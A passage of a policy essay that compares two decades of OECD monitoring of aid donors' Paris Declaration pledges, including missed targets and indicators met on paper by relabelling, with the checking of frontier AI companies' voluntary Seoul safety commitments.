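# What the monitoring of aid donors' pledges teaches about tracking voluntary AI safety commitments

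## What did aid donors and AI companies promise, and who checks?

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a government, agency or company makes publicly but is not legally required to keep. Since 2003, governments that give aid to poorer countries have made many such promises about how they will give it, and officials, researchers and campaigners have spent two decades trying to find out whether they kept them. In 2023, companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence began promising to test their models for severe dangers and to hold back any model whose dangers they could not reduce. These promises have been checked for only a few years. No published study appears to compare the two cases, so any lesson drawn from aid for AI is an inference that needs its own argument.

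### The problem that donors promised to fix

In the aid field, "aid effectiveness" means how well aid works, as distinct from how much donors give. Much of it depends on administration. In Malawi, donors pay for 55% of all health spending, and the money comes from 166 sources and passes through 265 organisations that run programmes, according to *Donor coordination to support universal health coverage in Malawi* (2024). The health ministry has to fit all of this into one national plan, and since 2011 it has run a regular survey to learn who is paying for what. *Health Sector Resource Mapping in Malawi* (Yoon, Twea and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ten largest funders supply about 90% of the money. Most of the other sources are therefore small, but the ministry still has to keep track of them. On average, 70% of the government staff who worked on one round of the survey had been replaced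 by the next.

In Ethiopia, too, donors to the health ministry set up their own systems for planning, accounting and reporting, and some closed their books on different dates from the ministry. One person interviewed for *Analyzing efforts to synergize the global health agenda of universal health coverage* recalled that the ministry had more than a hundred separate accounts because the financing schemes all differed.

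More effective aid, in this sense, appears in the receiving country's budget, arrives when the donor said it would, and goes through the country's own accounts. It involves fewer visits and reports. A donor that works this way gives up some control over its money.

### From Rome to the Grand Bargain

Representatives of 28 aid-receiving countries and more than 40 development institutions met in Rome in February 2003. In OECD DAC's *Rome Declaration on Harmonisation* (2003), the donors among them conceded that their many separate requirements were creating "unproductive transaction costs" for partner countries, the field's term for countries that receive aid and take part in monitoring it. (The DAC, or Development Assistance Committee, is where mostly Western donor governments set rules for aid and review one another. It is part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.) The donors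 promised to cut their missions, reviews and reporting demands, but they set no numerical targets and relied on peer pressure and each agency's assessment of itself to check progress.

Two years later, on 2 March 2005, ministers from donor and partner countries adopted the Paris Declaration, which set targets (OECD, 2005). Both sides made promises under the heading of "mutual accountability". Partner countries promised to write workable development strategies and to reform their budgeting and procurement. Donors promised to follow those strategies, to use the countries' own systems as far as possible and to release money on schedule.

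The ministers also agreed on twelve indicators. An indicator is a defined measurement that stands in for a promise, a target is the value it should reach by a given date, and a baseline is its starting value. For example, donors had promised to align their aid with national priorities, and the indicator was the share of aid to the government sector that the partner country's budget recorded. The target was to halve the unrecorded share by 2010, with at least 85% on budget, and the baseline was the 2005 figure from a panel of countries that volunteered to be measured. Eight of the twelve indicators mainly concern what donors do. Donors were to close two-thirds of the project offices they ran in parallel to government departments and conduct 40% of their field missions jointly. On untying aid, which means no longer requiring the recipient to buy from the donor's own firms, the target was only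 "continued progress over time".

The ministers set these targets for all signatories together. According to the notes attached to the declaration, the indicators mainly measure collective behaviour, and anyone applying them to a single donor should do so flexibly. A donor could therefore make no progress while the total improved. When donors and partner countries settled the final figures in July 2005, they also had to record one donor's reservation about how to judge the quality of partner countries' procurement and financial reforms. Still, the targets were a large step beyond Rome, because anyone could look up in 2010 whether the group had done what it said.

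At the next meeting, in Accra in 2008, halfway to the deadline, donors and partner countries renewed the Paris promises and put more weight on partner countries' leadership and the role of civil society. By the Busan meeting in late 2011, the deadline had passed and the signatories had fallen short of their goals, as the foreword to OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (2011) acknowledged. The Busan participants included civil society organisations and donors from outside the DAC. They created the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation (GPEDC), which took over the monitoring. They also agreed on broad principles, which GPEDC's leaflet *The Global Partnership at a Glance* lists as country ownership, a focus on results, inclusive partnerships, and transparency with mutual accountability.

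Humanitarian aid, the relief that follows wars and disasters, got its own agreement in 2016, the Grand Bargain between donors and the aid agencies that spend their money. Donors promised agencies more flexible, multi-year funding, and both sides promised to pass more of the money to local organisations. Signatories report on themselves each year, and until 2023 independent reviewers also wrote a yearly report. Bena (2025), in *Aid Effectiveness and the Challenge of Donor Accountability to Recipients*, found no formal or informal links between the Grand Bargain and the Global Partnership, although the two cover much of the same ground. Bena had worked in the Global Partnership's secretariat and represented two charities in the Grand Bargain, so the paper gives a frustrated insider's view.

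### What the AI companies promised

The AI promises accumulated faster. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. More companies joined later. In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The governments wrote this code themselves and invited companies to follow it. Since 2025 the OECD has offered a questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which organisations can describe how they follow the code.

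At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers added a promise that was easy to check, agreeing to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide that access.

In May 2024, a few weeks after that report, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later. In the commitments, "frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable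 as the most advanced ones of the day.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework is a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the wording. Companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also agree to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is stronger than any the aid donors made in Paris, because it could require a company to give up a product.

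It is also harder to measure. The signatories accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The text has no common indicators or baseline. A company may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, though it should still share more with its government or other trusted parties. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework.

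The Paris ministers scheduled two rounds of monitoring before a review meeting in 2008. The Seoul signatories set only one date, the French summit, and appointed no one to read the frameworks after publication.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not fill the gap either. At first 88 countries and international organisations, and 91 by a later count, endorsed a voluntary, non-binding declaration. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) found no accountability mechanisms or means of enforcement in it. Companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that they promised to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns severe risks, and Nolan mentions no review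 of how the Seoul signatories had done, though seven of the original signatories also signed in New Delhi, according to *The Big Picture*, a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda away from safety and towards the spread and use of AI. The summits themselves have thus provided no official follow-up on the promises companies made in Seoul.

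### Answering for conduct, and paying for it

People in both fields use "accountability" loosely, which obscures a distinction that Bena takes from the political scientists Anne Marie Goetz and Rob Jenkins. Answerability means that decision-makers must explain their conduct to the people it affects, while enforceability means that they face a consequence if that conduct falls short. A published report can support answerability without adding any enforceability.

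Bena knows of no case of anyone penalising a donor for a poor record on aid effectiveness. Donors often penalise the organisations they fund. In 2018 the charity Mercy Corps discovered that fraud might have cost it $639,000 of aid in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the British aid ministry immediately withdrew its funding. Two years earlier the Norwegian Refugee Council had reported losing €34,000 for emergency work in Palestine because a donor failed to answer six messages in four months, and Bena records no penalty for that donor.

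The Seoul text also has a heading on accountability, under which companies promise to keep their commitments, maintain internal governance frameworks, and assign roles and resources. These promises concern accountability inside the company, while the transparency promises make companies somewhat answerable to outsiders, within the limits on disclosure. The text sets no penalty for a breach, though legislation can. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) contrasts the European Union, which regulates the development of frontier AI, with the UK, which hosted the first summit but had not yet regulated it at the time of writing.

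This weakness makes the comparison worth trying. Donors and AI companies are both powerful, made their promises voluntarily, and hold most of the evidence. A donor's headquarters knows what it has budgeted for Malawi's clinics, while Malawi's ministry has to send out a survey to find out. An AI company knows what its own tests found and decides how much to publish. Both are also only weakly accountable to the people they affect. Shorten, Taylor and colleagues (2012) observed in *The International Health Partnership Plus* that many health aid agencies reveal little about how they make decisions and are more accountable to taxpayers at home than to recipients. An AI company answers first to its investors and customers, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm are neither. The two cases differ, above all because companies compete for a market, but they are similar enough for the record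 of one to inform the other.

### Four ways to check a promise

The simplest check is a self-report, in which the promiser describes its own compliance. A self-report is cheap and can draw on knowledge that no outsider has, but the promiser chooses what to include. An official indicator survey limits that choice, because the signatories agree on a set of measurements and appoint a body to collect the figures from everyone in the same form. The Paris monitoring worked this way. Donors and partner countries gathered data in each country, and a group hosted by the DAC added them up.

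In a peer review, donors or companies examine another that made the same promise. The Paris ministers named existing peer reviews as one of their tools. A scorecard is a published rating or ranking of those that made a promise against common criteria, usually by an outside group. The group can often work without the consent of those it rates, but it may have to rely on what they have made public.

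Real schemes mix these. The International Health Partnership, a 2007 agreement to apply the Paris principles to health aid, commissioned an independent consortium to rate its signatories, but the ratings relied on data the signatories reported themselves. As Shorten and colleagues describe, the signatories filled in a survey on indicators close to those of Paris. The consortium then graded each one: target achieved, some progress, or no evidence of progress. It had the signatories check the scorecards for accuracy. Participation was voluntary, and 15 donors and agencies and 10 countries took part in 2010. Canada, France, Germany and Italy had signed the agreement but did not take part.

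Any check that relies on indicators is open to box-ticking, which means meeting the indicator without making the change in practice that it was meant to show. Under the Paris target for joint missions, for example, two donors could visit a health ministry together, count the trip as a joint mission, and still each ask for a separate report. The share of joint missions would rise, but the ministry would have as many reports to write as before.

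## Did two decades of monitoring change how donors behave?

The ministers who endorsed the Paris Declaration gave themselves five years to change how aid worked, and the OECD ran three surveys to see whether they did. The *2006 Survey on Monitoring the Paris Declaration* covered 34 countries and 55 donors and supplied the 2005 baseline. The 2008 survey covered 55 countries, and 78 countries and territories volunteered for the last one, in 2011. Their responses covered more than $70 billion of aid, about three-quarters of all core aid to developing countries.

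In each country a government co-ordinator managed the survey, and one donor agency usually acted as the contact point for the other donors. The World Bank scored the quality of the country's development strategy and financial management on fixed scales. The surveys therefore tracked the commitments that both donors and recipient governments made in the Paris Declaration, so the two sides' records can be compared.

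### One target out of thirteen

Donors and partner countries met one of the thirteen Paris targets, according to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-2010* (2011). The twelve Paris indicators produced fifteen measurements, because three of them had two parts, but the OECD had too little data on the quality of procurement to set targets for two of the measurements.

Thirty-two of the original 34 countries took part in both the first survey and the last, so their figures allow a like-for-like comparison. The table shows these figures beside the 2010 figures for all countries with data. A dash means the figure does not apply or that the OECD judged the target on the original countries alone. The figures for untied aid are from 2009.

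| What the survey measured | 2005, original 32 | 2010, same 32 | 2010, all countries | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a workable development strategy | 19% | 52% | 37% | 75% |
| Countries whose financial management had improved since 2005 | – | – | 38% | 50% |
| Aid to government recorded in the country's budget | 44% | 46% | 41% | 85% |
| Technical co-operation through co-ordinated programmes | 49% | 51% | 57% | 50% |
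| Aid to government using the country's financial systems | 40% | 48% | – | 55% |
| Number of parallel project offices | 1,696 | 1,158 | – | 565 |
| Aid to government paid in the scheduled year and entered in its accounts | 42% | 43% | – | 71% |
| Untied aid | 87% | 89% | 86% | over 89% |
| Aid through shared programmes | 43% | 48% | 45% | 66% |
| Donor missions made jointly | 20% | 22% | 19% | 40% |
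| Country studies made jointly | 41% | 44% | 43% | 66% |
| Countries with a sound framework for tracking results | 7% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Countries where government and donors review each other | 44% | 50% | 38% | 100% |

The target that donors met was also the easiest. It concerned technical co-operation, meaning the advice, training and expertise that donors supply or pay for. In the original countries, the co-ordinated share had to rise only from 49% to 50%. It reached about 60% by 2007 and then fell to 51%, which was still enough to meet the target.

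Other measures followed the same path on a smaller scale. The share of aid on budget rose from 44% to 48% in 2007, then fell to 46%, and the share of joint missions rose from 20% to 24%, then fell to 22%. The 2008 results showed that progress was too slow, and ministers meeting in Accra that year responded with sharper promises, including one to treat partner countries' own systems as the "first option" for aid to the public sector. Two years later several of the gains had shrunk, which makes it harder to credit the surveys with much influence. However, the number of parallel project offices fell faster after 2007 than before.

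### Receiving governments moved further

The raw figures are hard to compare because some targets were more demanding than others. A rough way to compare them is to calculate how much of the distance from baseline to target each side covered in the original countries. Partner countries covered a little over half of it on development strategies and about half on results frameworks. Donors covered about half on the use of countries' financial systems and on project offices, about a fifth on shared programmes, about a tenth on joint missions and joint studies, and 5% or less on budgets and predictability.

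The partner countries' record was mixed too. Rwanda and Tanzania became the first countries to score an A for their development strategies, and Kenya went from a D to a B. But of the 52 countries with scores for financial management in both years, 20 improved, 19 stayed the same and 13 got worse.

Donors were supposed to send more money through partner countries' systems as those systems improved, but the OECD found at best a weak relationship between the quality of a country's systems and how much donors used them. Burkina Faso had one of the two highest scores for financial management in the 2011 survey and Nepal had one of the lower ones, yet donors put a larger share of their aid through Nepal's systems. In Afghanistan, the score rose between 2007 and 2010 while donors' use of the systems fell by almost half. Among the ten countries with high scores, use ranged from 20% in Kosovo to 70%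 in Moldova.

According to the OECD, donors feared misuse of the money and were reluctant to give up control or the ability to claim particular results as their own. Accounting played little part in the OECD's explanations. Officials in partner countries often blamed rules set at donors' headquarters, which staff in the country could not change.

### Donors differed, though the ranking is shaky

BetterAid, a coalition of civil society groups, used the 2011 data to count how many targets each donor had met. According to Social Watch's *Aid effectiveness targets have been missed*, Denmark met seven, Ireland six, Australia and Sweden five each, the UK three, France two and the United States one. As a group, donors met one of the nine global targets for which they were mainly responsible.

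These counts are more useful for showing that donors differed than for ranking them. The OECD warns that the survey covered a larger share of some donors' programmes than of others', and that some countries were harder to work in. A donor that paid into a fund managed by another donor could also look worse than it was. France was near the bottom of the BetterAid count, but it was one of six national donors that put at least two-thirds of their aid to governments through the recipient countries' own financial systems. Japan was another of the six, but Perakis (2011), in *What Happens When Donors Fail to Meet Their Commitments?*, found Japan's good results hard to reconcile with how people on the ground saw it.

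Every donor in the survey faced the same indicators and deadline, so monitoring alone cannot explain why Denmark did so much better than the United States. Brookings' *It's Complicated*, a commentary published the day the results came out, points to domestic politics. It says that few heads of aid agencies, however good their intentions, had the backing at home to deliver what their governments had signed. If that is right, a survey could at most help a donor that was already inclined to change.

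### The evaluators were kinder

The Paris Declaration also called for an independent evaluation, which reached a more favourable verdict a few months before the final survey results appeared. *The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (Wood, Betts, Etta and colleagues, 2011) combined more than 50 studies carried out over four years in 22 partner countries and 18 donor agencies. Independent teams wrote the country studies, and each partner country managed its own study.

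The evaluators looked for plausible contributions from the Declaration rather than proof that it had caused change, because they reasoned that a political statement cannot cause change by itself. In each country the teams asked whether development results had improved, then whether aid had contributed, and finally whether Paris-style reforms had added anything to aid's contribution. At each step they were to consider other explanations, including that the results would have come anyway.

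The best evidence came from health. Most countries had made some progress there, and two-thirds of the evaluations found that the reforms had improved aid's contribution. In Malawi, evaluators concluded that working through a shared health programme had let donors put more money into the sector, and that better outcomes had largely followed. Most countries had made little progress for the poorest people, especially women and girls, and the reforms could do little about it. No country team found a direct and immediate link between the Declaration and development results.

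The original complaint was the burden of dealing with so many donors. Wood and colleagues were disappointed to find that this burden had fallen little and in a few cases had increased. In Zambia, donor and government officials spent so much time in co-ordination meetings for the health sector that the burden of managing aid seemed to be growing.

The evaluators' case for the Paris Declaration rests more on expectations than on measured practice. About twenty years earlier, donors commonly competed with one another and ran whatever projects they liked. By 2011 this was unusual enough to attract criticism, and partner governments cited the Paris standards when they demanded better. The evaluators also thought that the twelve indicators had received too much attention. Many of the Declaration's 56 commitments had no indicator but were at least as important as some that did, so a count of missed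 targets could understate what had changed.

Michael Quinn Patton, an evaluation specialist whom the managers commissioned to audit the evaluation, judged that its conclusions followed the evidence closely. But there was least evidence on donors. The World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly, several important donors did not study their own headquarters, and the country studies covered donors' conduct less fully than their designers had hoped. Where the evaluators did assess donors, they agreed with the survey. With some "striking exceptions", donors had shown less commitment than partner countries, even though the changes asked of them were easier. Most had treated reform by the partner country as a precondition for their own.

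The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the evaluators were most positive about norms, partnerships and reforms in partner countries, while the surveys' most negative findings were about what donors did with their money.

### The record since 2011

The OECD's *Assessing Progress towards Effective development co-operation* lists the Global Partnership's 2014 and 2016 monitoring rounds as the successors to the 2011 survey. The latest round, which ran from 2023 to 2026, can be compared with the 2018 figures. It drew on reports from 44 partner governments, far fewer than in 2011, and from 93 donors and other development partners.

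The results are poor. *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective* (OECD, 2026) reports that the share of aid recorded on partner countries' budgets fell from 61% in 2018 to 41% in 2026. The untied share of DAC members' bilateral aid (aid given directly by one government, not through an international body) slipped from 82% in 2017 to 79% in 2024. Donors made little and declining use of countries' own data and statistics. Their use of countries' frameworks for setting and tracking results had stagnated, as had the forward spending plans that a finance ministry needs to budget more than a year ahead. Payments within the year remained fairly predictable.

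In 2010, 41% of aid was on budget across the 78 countries surveyed, the same share as in 2026. This match is partly luck, because the two surveys covered different countries and governments have some say over what they enter in a budget. The figures for untied aid make a better comparison, since both cover all of DAC members' bilateral aid. Members reported 79% of it as untied in 2009 and the same share in 2024, after fifteen more years of monitoring.

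Partner countries again did somewhat better. Almost all now have a national development plan, and their financial management has improved in key areas, though procurement and budget transparency still lag. Donors nonetheless make only modest use of these systems, much as in 2010. Partner countries also fall short on accountability, since only about half publish reports on the progress of their plans.

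Aid on budget fell by twenty percentage points, which suggests that donors can return to old practices quite easily, even if expectations of them kept rising. Wood and colleagues had written in 2011 that there was "no going back" because those expectations would keep rising.

### What the figures can and cannot show

None of this shows whether monitoring worked, because nobody can observe what the same donors would have done without it. Nearly all the large Western donors signed the Declaration, so there is no similar unmonitored group to compare them with. The recipient countries volunteered for the surveys, and a government that volunteers to measure its donors may already be more interested than others in managing them. The OECD says the Paris surveys were meant to check whether the signatories had kept their promises, and did not examine the causes of progress or failure in any detail.

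Whether a target counts as met can depend on which countries are included. In the original 32 countries, the untied share of aid rose from 87% to 89%, enough to meet the target of continued progress. Across all 78, it fell from 89% to 86%, and the OECD recorded the target as missed. This may be partly because more middle-income countries had joined by then, and donors tie more of their aid to many of them. If only the original 32 countries were counted, donors and partner countries would have met two targets instead of one.

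Stricter use of the definitions could have made progress look smaller than it was. By 2011, some national co-ordinators had more experience and were more willing to hold donors to the agreed reporting criteria. If they rejected claims that their predecessors had accepted in 2006, a donor could have improved and still received a lower figure. The OECD welcomes this strictness as a sign of accountability, and it probably is, but it makes the 2006 and 2011 figures harder to compare.

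Other influences could have moved the figures in either direction. Many of the Declaration's reforms began well before 2005, and some donors had already made much of the progress when they signed, so part of the improvement in the surveys might have happened anyway. The financial crisis then squeezed aid budgets, and attention shifted from well-governed poor countries to fragile states, where donors are much less willing to use government systems. In the 12 fragile states in a special 2011 survey, 27% of aid to governments went through the country's financial systems, compared with 48% in the original 32 countries. Aid was also falling by 2026.

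Comparing practices that had targets with a related problem that had none gives some indication of whether monitoring changed donors' behavior. The Paris and Accra agreements set no target for fragmentation, the spreading of aid across ever more donors and projects. Between 2005 and 2009, the number of donors in the average sector of a partner country rose from 7.4 to 9.6. Joint missions and joint studies, which did have targets, rose slightly over roughly the same years. We would expect this pattern if monitoring had held back a decline in coordination, but the evidence is weak. The amount of aid available in partner countries grew by 28% over the period, which could have drawn in more donors regardless of monitoring, and a donor can join a mission far more easily than it can leave a sector.

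The other comparison is between donors and partner countries, since the same surveys covered both. Partner countries changed more, and they also had more to lose. Donors can withhold aid from a government that fails to reform, while most partner countries have no comparable hold over donors. Many poor countries had first written national strategies because they needed one to qualify for debt relief. This suggests that measurement changes behaviour mainly when it has consequences. But partner countries may have changed more for other reasons. The evaluators found that they carried out many of the reforms because they needed better budgeting and procurement for their own purposes, and countries that start from a low base have more room to improve.

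### Two readings

Perakis takes the results as evidence that the monitoring failed to change donors' incentives. Unpredictable aid is worth an estimated 15–20% less to those who receive it, yet donors value the freedom to give or withhold money as politics requires, and the people who suffer from the waste have no vote in donor countries. An international promise makes it slightly harder politically to carry on as before, but evidently not hard enough, since the predictable share of aid rose by one percentage point in five years. Perakis also objects that the DAC was assessing its own members, and argues that a more independent watchdog would have reported twelve missed targets out of thirteen with more outrage. This is plausible, but the 2011 survey cannot test it, because the OECD's figures were public and groups such as BetterAid were already using them to criticise individual donors.

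Brookings reads the same results more favourably. Before the Paris Declaration, discussions of aid quality had been vague, and without targets nobody would have known how far donors had fallen short. The indicators gave governments and donors a common agenda, and even complaints that the indicators measured the wrong things improved the debate. On this view, the targets failed because ministers had offered a bureaucratic remedy for a political problem, and the right response was to keep the targets and involve politicians.

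These readings are largely compatible, because one concerns whether donors changed and the other whether anyone could tell. The surveys clearly produced information. They also gave reformers in partner governments a standard to cite, which probably helped, given the number of examples in the country evaluations. The case that monitoring changed donors is much weaker. It rests on donors closing project offices and making more use of countries' financial systems, and even there the surveys cannot separate the effect of being measured from the effect of reforms that donors had already planned.

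The claim that monitoring slowed a decline is harder to assess, and the later figures do not support it. If monitoring had been restraining donors, the share of aid on budget should have held up reasonably well while it continued. Instead, the share fell by a third between 2018 and 2026. A defender of the claim could reply that monitoring had weakened by then, with fewer countries taking part, and that the share fell because donors were under less pressure. The data fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the view that monitoring had never put much pressure on donors.

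The Global Partnership now puts more weight on how governments and donors respond to the monitoring results. By May 2026, 22 partner governments had met donors and other groups to discuss their country's results and agree on changes. Donors at these meetings promised to align more closely with national systems and make their aid more predictable, largely repeating what they had promised in Paris in 2005. This time they made the promises to particular governments, which will see whether the money arrives.

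## Which indicators changed practice, and which could be met on paper?

Donors met only one Paris target, on co-ordinated technical co-operation, and the OECD documented the clearest relabelling on that target. Some of the missed targets left less room for relabelling because of how donors arrived at the numbers they reported, and those targets probably captured more real change.

The OECD's *2008 Survey on Monitoring the Paris Declaration* (2008) prints the questionnaires and the accompanying definitions. Each donor's office in a country answered up to nineteen questions, and the government answered three. For several indicators, the guidance gave donors a short list of yes-or-no tests to apply to each activity. But the questionnaire required only the resulting total, in dollars or number of offices, so donors did not submit their answers to the tests.

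Others in the country could still challenge the total. For the last survey, the OECD told each government's co-ordinator, in *Encuesta de 2011 de seguimiento de la declaración de Paris* (2010), to call a meeting where officials, donors, members of parliament and civil society groups would check the figures. Co-ordinators had about a month to do this between the donors' deadline and their own. They then sent the OECD a spreadsheet of combined results, but did not have to send the donors' questionnaires.

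The five indicators below show how much depended on the definition.

| Indicator | How the OECD calculated it | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Co-ordinated technical co-operation | Technical co-operation through co-ordinated programmes ÷ all technical co-operation | Donors' country offices |
| Parallel project offices | A count of offices | Donors' country offices |
| Aid on budget | Aid entered in the budget ÷ aid that donors paid out for the government sector (inverted if the budget figure is larger) | The government for the budget, donors for the payments |
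| Use of the country's finance systems | Average of the sums that used its budget procedures, its financial reporting and its auditing ÷ aid paid out for the government sector | Donors' country offices |
| Untied aid | Untied bilateral aid ÷ all bilateral aid | Donors' headquarters, through the DAC |

### The target that donors met

Technical co-operation counted as co-ordinated only if the country's authorities had communicated clear objectives for building up skills and institutions, as part of a wider strategy, and the donor's support was aligned with those objectives. The authorities also had to control the support or, where several donors were involved, be included in arrangements for co-ordinating them.

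Words like "clear", "aligned" and "control" leave a lot to the judgement of the person filling in the form. The OECD warned against taking the twelve-point rise between 2005 and 2007 at face value. Some donors had counted as co-ordinated any technical co-operation that the government had agreed to, or any assistance inside a large programme led by a multilateral agency. The first of these readings covers almost all technical co-operation, because donors rarely send advisers to a ministry that has not agreed to have them. The OECD concluded that the improvement in the countries concerned was apparently due entirely to changes in reporting.

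The country figures for co-ordinated technical co-operation also changed implausibly fast. In two years the share rose from 3% to 56% in Burkina Faso, from 5% to 66% in Peru and from 15% to 75% in Mali, while it fell from 93% to 39% in Cape Verde. One Asian country reported that 89% of its technical co-operation was co-ordinated, although its country report indicated that it had no coherent strategy for building capacity and that donors' activities were still fragmented. Malawi reported 52%, just enough to meet the target, but described its technical co-operation as "mostly isolated interventions".

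This is good evidence that relabelling happened, but not of how much, because the OECD does not name the donors or estimate how much of the rise they account for. The indicator may have fallen after 2007 because co-ordinators had started to reject generous claims, or because co-ordination itself had got worse. Either way, the OECD found in 2011 that support for capacity was still driven by what donors wanted to supply, which is the problem the indicator was meant to track.

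### Counting project offices

A project implementation unit is an office that runs a donor's project, handling its purchasing, accounts and reports. It is parallel if it works outside the recipient country's institutions at the donor's request. Donors counted a unit as parallel if at least three of these four statements were true, and otherwise as integrated: the unit answers to the donor and not to a ministry, the donor sets the terms of reference for staff appointed from outside, the donor appoints most of the professional staff, and local staff earn more than civil servants.

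This is tighter than the definition of co-ordination, but losing a single point can remove a unit from the count. Suppose a unit pays civil service salaries but answers to the donor, which picks the staff and sets their terms of reference. It scores three and is counted. If the ministry formally takes over the terms of reference, the score drops to two and the unit is no longer counted, though the same people do the same work for the same donor. Merging two units also lowers the count, since an office with one employee counts the same as an office with 200.

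In the 33 countries that took part in the first two surveys, the number of parallel units fell from 1,817 to 1,601. The OECD gave three reasons. Some donors had really closed units or moved their work into ministries, as the World Bank did in Albania. Other units' projects had ended. Some donors had reclassified their units, in some cases using the more specific definition in the 2008 guidance to take existing units off the list. Elsewhere, a closer reading of the guidance added units to the list.

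The net fall of 216 combines a fall of 524 across some countries with a rise of 308 across others. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the count rose from 34 to 146. Part of the net fall was therefore probably real, but nobody can tell how much without checking the units one by one.

### Aid on budget, and errors that cancel out

For aid on budget, the government reported how much aid it had entered in the annual budget as the legislature first approved it, excluding later revisions because governments often make them after the fact. Donors reported how much they had paid out for the government sector. The score was the budget figure divided by the payments, but the OECD inverted the fraction when the budget figure was larger, so overstating aid in the budget lowered the score just as understating it did.

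A donor has few ways to improve this figure on paper. It can send the finance ministry an accurate forecast in time for the budget, but that is part of what the Paris ministers wanted. However, the donor may change nothing except its forecast. The OECD uses a list from a group of African budget officials that gives eight ways of capturing aid, and an entry in the budget is only one of them. Aid can appear in the budget document and still bypass the treasury, the government's accounts and its auditors.

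A donor can also do everything right and still score badly because of how the recipient government draws up its budget. According to the OECD, Rwanda's budget law leaves out money that government departments do not control, and Cambodia leaves out grant-funded technical co-operation because the government has little say over it. Some governments budget for less than donors forecast because they expect delays. Colombia and the Philippines enter a single estimate for all grants and see no need for more detail.

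The way the OECD added up the figures mattered even more than these choices. Suppose two donors each pay out 100, and the budget records 150 for one and 50 for the other. Both totals are 200, so they match perfectly, although each entry is wrong by half of what the donor paid. If each donor is scored separately, by dividing the smaller figure by the larger, the scores are 67% and 50%, which average 58%.

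In 2007 Kenya's budget listed $660 million of aid and donors paid out $445 million, a score of 67%. Benin's budget listed $101 million and donors paid out $356 million, a score of 28%. Adding the two countries' figures together gives a score of 95%, because the excess in Kenya's budget largely offsets the shortfall in Benin's.

The OECD published two figures for how closely budgets matched payments in 2007. The match was 89% when all the money in the 33 countries was pooled, but the headline figure was 48%. A simple average of the country scores is about 70%, so the headline must rest on a finer comparison, probably donor by donor within each country. The note under the table explains only when the fraction was inverted. Governments had been encouraged to report their figures separately for each donor, which would have made such a comparison possible.

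Whether the target was met depended on the method of calculation. The target was 85%, and the pooled figure for 2005 was already 88%. If the OECD had used the pooled figure, donors and governments would have met the target in the baseline year without changing anything.

### Using the country's finance systems

This indicator measured the route the money took. Aid counted as using the country's budget procedures if it met three of four conditions: the legislature had approved it in the budget, it followed the usual spending procedures, it passed through the treasury, and the donor did not require a separate bank account. For financial reporting, donors had to accept the government's ordinary reports and not ask for a separate accounting system. For auditing, the national audit office had to be responsible, and the donor could not normally ask for an extra audit. The donor also had to accept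 either the office's standards or its timetable.

Most of these are questions of fact, such as whether a project has its own bank account. But a donor can keep a separate account, meet the other three conditions and still count all of the money as using budget procedures. The average of the three parts can also hide differences between them. Donors in Honduras paid out $331 million for the government sector in 2007. The country's score was 55%, but $283 million went through its budget procedures and only $88 million through its auditors.

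A more serious weakness is in the denominator, aid for the government sector. Money that a donor pays a charity counts toward it if the contract falls under an agreement with a ministry, but not if the donor contracts with the charity directly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a donor gives 100 to the government sector and puts 40 of it through the country's systems, for a score of 40%. If it moves 20 of the other 60 into direct contracts with charities, its score rises to 50%, though the amount going through the country's systems is still 40. The same move could also improve the donor's figure for aid on budget.

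Where the score rose, the OECD could often point to a change in the aid itself. In Zambia, use of the country's finance systems went from 34% to 59% in two years, partly because three more donors began to pay directly into the national budget. Such budget support uses the country's systems by definition, and the donor gives up control of the money. The rise in the original countries between 2005 and 2010 is therefore some of the better evidence that practice changed. But the OECD reports that individual donor governments put a fairly constant share of their aid through country systems over those years, while multilateral bodies such as the World Bank increased their share. Governments may have contributed to that increase by paying into programmes that those bodies ran.

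The target also changed, from an indicative 80% in the 2008 survey to 55% in the 2011 report, and donors missed both. The OECD calculated the 55% from each country's latest score for financial management, as the Paris rules set out.

### Untied aid and who gets the contract

Donors' headquarters told the DAC how much of their aid was untied, meaning that recipients need not spend it with the donor's own firms. Data for the other four indicators came from questionnaires, but this figure did not, and the meetings in partner countries played no part in it. DAC peer reviewers did look at the donors' reports.

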